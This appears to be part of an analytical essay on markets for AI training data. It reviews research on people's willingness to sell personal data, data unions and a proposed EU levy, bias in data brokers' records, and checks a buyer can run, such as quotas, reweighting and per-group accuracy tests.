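A market that pays individuals also needs people willing to sell. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) asked 2,500 American users of X, formerly Twitter, whether they would share an archive of their account data. In the first of two experiments, some participants were asked to donate the archive to researchers. Others received an offer from a single researcher, or from a marketplace with at least 25 interested researchers. The suggested price was either $0.25 to $1 or $1 to $1.75.

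Willingness to provide data was 12 to 25 percentage points higher in the marketplace groups than among participants asked to donate. Most of that difference seems to be due to money, since single offers of payment also produced more willingness than donation requests. Willingness was only 6.8 points higher with the marketplace than with a single offer. Suggesting a higher price did not make people more willing to sell through the marketplace.

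In the second experiment, participants were 5.5 points less willing to sell to small and medium-sized companies than to researchers, a difference that could be due to chance. A tool that removed sensitive information from the archive did not significantly change their willingness to sell. In both experiments, the most common reason people gave for refusing was that they wanted to know who would use their data.

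About 64% of participants named a minimum price within the range the researchers had told them to expect, which tops out below $2. Earlier studies had offered $5 to $10 for similar archives. The suggested range probably influenced participants' answers, and data externalities can also push asking prices down.

The seller's total income also depends on the number of buyers. Twenty-five buyers paying $1 each would bring in $25, more than a single sale at $10, but three would bring in only $3 for the same loss of privacy. The experiments assumed that the buyers existed, whereas real marketplaces have struggled to attract them.

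Nobody in the experiments handed over an archive. The researchers told participants at the end that they would not collect any data. Participants came from Prolific, a paid survey site, so they may be more willing than most to sell things online for a dollar. The results support the modest claim that more people would share data for a little money than for none, but not that the money would be worth much to anyone.

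### Selling alone, through a union or through a levy

People with replaceable data have little power to bargain alone. Suppose 100,000 patients each have a suitable X-ray and a company needs only 10,000. If enough of them would accept $1, the company can buy all it needs for $10,000, and the other 90,000 patients get nothing. If all the patients sold through one body that asked $10 an image, the company would have to pay $100,000 or go without.

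Jia and colleagues favor such data unions, including temporary ones that form around a single training task. Cooperatives already exist, such as MIDATA in healthcare, and the agreement at Le Monde shows what an established union can win. But Oderinwale and Kazlauskas say collective bargaining over data is still at an early stage. A union that shared the $100,000 equally among its 100,000 members would give each of them $1, before paying its staff. If it paid only the 10,000 whose images the company chose, the rest would have a reason to leave and undercut it.

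Like a broker, a data union is an intermediary that takes a share to cover its costs. But it is accountable to the people whose data it sells, who can replace its managers if they dislike the terms. For people whose data is replaceable, this may be better than selling without an intermediary.

*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper published on November 10 by the European think tank Open Future, abandons individual sales for most public content. It argues that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the material that AI models learn from. The largest developers sign deals with the largest rights holders, which leaves out small creators and small developers. The two deal lists are consistent with this, as is the arithmetic for Reddit, where a separate contract with each user would cost far more than the user's posts bring in.

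Open Future proposes a levy instead. Any company that sells access to AI models in the EU, and trained them on publicly available content, would pay a percentage of that revenue into one European fund, regardless of where the company was based or where the training took place. In return, creators would lose their current right under EU copyright law to opt out of such training. They could still keep work out by putting it behind a paywall, and then license it separately.

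Most of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, the organizations that already distribute royalties for music and books. Authors and performers would have a guaranteed share. A fixed part would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. Research would be exempt, and so would open-source models until someone sold access to them.

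The levy avoids most of the problems of a direct market. Nobody has to find sellers, negotiate thousands of prices or work out how much one blog post improved a model. But creators lose the right to refuse, unless they hide their work from the public, and their payment may have little to do with how useful their work was. False names could become a problem here too if the fund paid per registered work. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which would gain easier access to content, but says the proposal is its own.

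The paper does not settle how large the shares in the fund should be, and a levy could still bring individuals very little. In a hypothetical case, a 1% levy on €10 billion in revenue would raise €100 million. Divided among 20 million creators, that would be €5 each, even if libraries got nothing and the fund cost nothing to run.

The levy would not help the patients in the running example, because hospital archives are not publicly available. They would depend on the contract between the company and the clinic. The company could insist that the clinic pass on $4 an image, but if finding each patient and sending the money cost $5, the clinic would spend $2,500 to distribute $2,000. The clinic might do more for patients by spending the money on their care, or by asking for free use of the finished software.

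## Checking whether direct purchase reduces bias

The remaining claim from Lu and colleagues is that payment may make purchased data less biased by drawing in smaller and more varied sources. This requires four steps:

1. Payment persuades data holders that brokers have missed to offer their data.
2. Buyers find these new sellers.
3. Buyers choose their data over data from larger or more familiar sources.
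4. A model trained on the data makes fewer mistakes on the groups that earlier datasets left out.

Several experiments have tested how payment affects who participates. Small sellers seem unlikely to be found and chosen. The overlap score for a clinic with 100 X-rays is unreliable, and a separate contract with the clinic costs the company more than the images do. Lu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy across all test images together, so their results can't show whether any particular group would benefit.

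### Gaps and errors in broker data

The claim also assumes that brokers' data leave some groups out. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński (2022), in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, tested this on Experian, a credit bureau that also sells marketing data. They took 8,930 North Carolina voters from each of four racial and ethnic groups, with the same mix of ages in each. They sent Experian the voters' names and addresses, bought the ages it had on file, and compared those ages with the voter records.

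| Voters | Correct age | Wrong or uncertain age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

The researchers accepted only ages that Experian marked as exact. Accepting its estimates as well raises the share of correct ages to 71% for white voters and 62% for Hispanic voters, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Accuracy also varied a lot with voters' age. Experian had the right age for 80% of white voters over 57 but only 32% of Hispanic voters under 26.

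Poverty explains only part of this. In a statistical model that held age, sex and local poverty constant, a typical white man had a 40% chance of a missing or wrong record. For a Hispanic man of the same age in a similar area, the chance works out at about 55%. (Kaplan and colleagues call this an 83% increase in risk, but 83% is the increase in the odds.) The study covers one product from one broker, and people who never registered to vote may be even harder to find in such files. Equifax sells a similar service but refused the researchers access after they explained what they were studying.

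A broker's file can also be wrong about people it does include. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared brokers' profiles of internet users with what the same users had told a survey company. On average, 14 brokers identified men correctly 42% of the time, when guessing would give about 50% if the survey panel had equal numbers of men and women. The brokers did better than chance on age (32% against 18% for people aged 35 to 44) and on interests such as sport (87% against 67%). Shared devices probably caused some of the errors, since accuracy on gender was 51% in homes without children and 37% in homes with them.

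Changing brokers may not reduce bias. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (Neumann, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) reports on five field tests with 15 brokers. Better-off people were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Klein's *MIT professor sheds light on how data deserts, inaccuracy, and inequality skew digital profiles* reports that Tucker's team also found worse data on less educated households and no relationship between a dataset's price and its accuracy.

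Direct purchase might improve accuracy because the seller knows the people concerned. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective for reaching the ‘right’ customers?*, Neumann and Tucker found that advertisers trying to reach managers who buy computer systems did better with demographic data from a business's own audience than with brokers' data.

Direct purchase can do less about missing records. *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) distinguishes biased data from data that don't exist. Poorer people leave fewer records because they have less internet access and less contact with banks and formal employers. A direct market could bring in X-rays that a rural clinic has never offered to anyone, but it can't supply X-rays of people who never had one.

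All of this evidence comes from consumer profiles. A broker of X-rays would have different gaps, depending mostly on which hospitals it had signed up.

### Who agrees to sell

People who accept an offer for their data may differ from those who refuse. For *Information Frictions and Heterogeneity in Valuations of Personal Data* (2022), Collis, Moehring and colleagues asked 4,149 American Facebook users for the lowest price they would accept for all their Facebook data, including private messages. The sample resembled the US internet population. Participants knew that a computer might later draw a random offer for them. If the offer exceeded their price, they would receive the full offer for uploading their data. Their price affected only whether they sold, not how much they received, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The draw selected 18 people to sell, and 14 did.

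The median price was $750. It was $1,000 for white participants and $500 for Black participants, and $1,000 for men and $558 for women. People with low incomes asked for as little as half what richer people did. The differences by race and gender remained after the researchers controlled for income, education, age, Facebook use and views on privacy. But prices varied far more between individuals than between groups. A quarter of participants wanted at least $10,000, and all these characteristics together explained only about 3% of the variation in the logarithm of price.

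A buyer that offered everyone $600 would therefore attract more than half of the Black users but less than half of the white users. This supports the claim that direct purchase reduces bias, since Experian's records were worse for Black voters. But these users would join partly because they ask for less, so the buyer would get a more varied dataset by underpaying some of the people in it.

Collis and colleagues then told participants either that Facebook expected to earn about $400 from each North American user over three years, or that users in a privacy settlement had received $400 each. About 29% of participants changed their price. Among those who had asked for less than $400, 53% changed their price, nearly always raising it. Women, Black participants and people with lower incomes were more likely to change theirs, which narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them. A second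 sample, 652 members of a group that campaigns for data payments, responded in much the same way. A market that told people what their data earn would treat them more fairly, but buyers on a fixed budget would get less data from the groups that had been selling cheaply.

The wording of an offer also matters. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024) describes an experiment with 5,028 Facebook users, in which people asked for 37% less for their data when the first prices they saw ran from $0 to $50 instead of $50 to $100. Those who valued their data least were generally younger, poorer and less educated, and the wording also influenced them more. An offer designed to collect as much data as possible can therefore overrepresent them. A company may be able to avoid this while giving up little data. Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimate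 that it should choose a different offer if it values a 10% reduction in bias more than 0.36% more data.

Low payments can also have the opposite effect. *Nonrepresentativeness in Population Health Research* (Dutz, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that mailed blood collection kits to 882 random Chicago addresses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each household received a random offer of $0, $100 or $500 for returning a sample. The table shows the share of households that returned one.

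| Neighborhood | $0 | $100 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 8.9% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| Mostly non-white | 4.4% | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| Less poverty | 9.7% | 23.7% | 31.6% |
| More poverty | 2.2% | 9.1% | 27.3% |

An offer of $100 raised participation everywhere but widened the gap between white and non-white neighborhoods from 4.5 to 14.6 percentage points. An offer of $500 nearly closed the gap, but only 134 households received it and about 39 took part, so the exact figures are uncertain. In *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials*, Benson, Patel and Bayes also associate payments with smaller enrollment gaps between Black and white patients.

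The results of the two kinds of study probably differ because a Facebook user only has to download a file, while a blood donor has to draw blood, mail it and trust the researchers with it. Medical data seem closer to the blood samples, in which case a payment of a few dollars could make a dataset less representative than no payment.

In the running example, though, the clinics decide whether to sell. If every clinic spends $8,000 on preparation, at $20 an image it needs 400 images to break even on a single sale. The rural clinic with 100 X-rays would lose $6,000. A price per image therefore attracts large clinics, which brokers were probably already approaching.

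### How automated selection can undo the benefit

Even if the rural clinic and others like it join, the company's software may still pass over them because it ranks sellers by how closely their data resembles a reference sample from a single clinic.

In a simplified example, patients in groups A and B have X-rays that differ visibly, and each image's embedding is a single number, 0 for group A and 1 for group B. A collection's average embedding is then the share of its images from group B. The company's reference sample is 90% group A, so its average is 0.1. The hospitals that will use the software have 60% group A patients and 40% group B, so their average is 0.4.

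| Seller's images | Average | Distance from reference sample | Distance from future patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% A, 10% B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Software that ranks sellers by the distance between averages, one of the measures Lu and colleagues tested, puts the 90/10 seller first. The other seller has exactly the right mix for the patients the classifier will serve, but the software scores that mix as less relevant. If the company then uses its purchase as the reference sample for the next order, it will keep buying the wrong mix.

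Lu and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this problem because the buyer's test images came from the same distribution as its reference sample. A seller whose data matched the sample therefore also matched the test images.

A measure of diversity would help in this case, because the 60/40 seller's images vary more. Their variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But images from a seller with 40% group A and 60% group B also have a variance of 0.24, and those from a 50/50 seller have 0.25. The company can therefore use diversity to avoid a one-sided dataset, but not to find the mix its future patients need.

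### Checks a buyer can run

The company can start by comparing each group's share of its reference sample, and of each clinic's archive, with that group's share of future patients. This is cheap if someone has already recorded the groups. Kaplan and colleagues paid Experian only $518 for about 35,700 records, because the voter file listed each person's race and age for free. A clinic would have to count its patients by age, sex and race, and it may refuse to report very small groups that could identify someone. Even if the totals match, a dataset might have enough women and enough people over 70 but hardly any women over 70. The totals also don't show whether the diagnoses are equally reliable for every group.

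If the comparison reveals a shortage, the company can set a quota. Suppose it wants 1,000 X-rays from rural clinics that have 100 each. Each clinic needs $2,000 for its images and $6,000 for preparation, and each contract costs the company $5,000. The ten clinics together cost $130,000, compared with $30,000 for the same number of images from two ordinary clinics. A quota also fails if too few of the right images exist, and it still leaves out patients who can't get to a clinic.

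A buyer who gets data directly from individuals can pay more where participation is low. In the Chicago study, offers of $100 in mostly white neighborhoods and $500 in mostly non-white ones produced similar participation, 25.9% and 28.7%. With 1,000 invitations to each kind of neighborhood, those payments would total about $169,000, compared with $294,000 if everyone were offered $500. But people may object when they learn that others got five times as much, and payments that depend on race could break discrimination law. Higher pay also won't persuade people who refuse at any price.

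Reweighting costs almost nothing. If the company has bought 9,000 images from group A and 1,000 from group B, it can restore a 60/40 mix by counting each group A image as two-thirds of an image and each group B image as four. For estimating an average, the standard formula for effective sample size gives

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² / 20,000 = 5,000

The company has the right mix, but only as much precision as it would get from 5,000 equally weighted images. Any unusual feature of the 1,000 group B images now counts four times as much.

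Reweighting also assumes that the people in the dataset resemble the missing members of their group. In *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, Lin found that two corrections for self-selection worked well when a company used consumer data for inference. But in the Chicago study, Dutz and colleagues reweighted the unpaid and $100 samples by neighborhood race and poverty, and still advised caution about using them to estimate infection rates. Even within a neighborhood, people who mail in blood for $100 may differ in health from those who don't.

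The most direct check is to test the classifier on each group separately. Suppose it is right for 90% of group A and 70% of group B. On a test set with the 90/10 mix, its overall accuracy is 88%, which hides the gap between the groups. Among future patients, its accuracy would be 82%, and three in ten group B patients would get a wrong result. The company's 100 reference images include only ten from group B, so the standard error for that group would be about 14 percentage points, too large for a useful estimate. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 230 group B images, which would cost $4,600 at $20 each, plus a radiologist's time to confirm the diagnoses. The company can't also use those images for training.

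Such a test can reveal a problem but not fix it, and it covers only patients who have an X-ray. Tucker calls it "algorithmic exclusion" when a system can't make a prediction about someone because it lacks data on them. The classifier could be equally accurate for both groups and still not help patients who live too far from an X-ray machine to be scanned.
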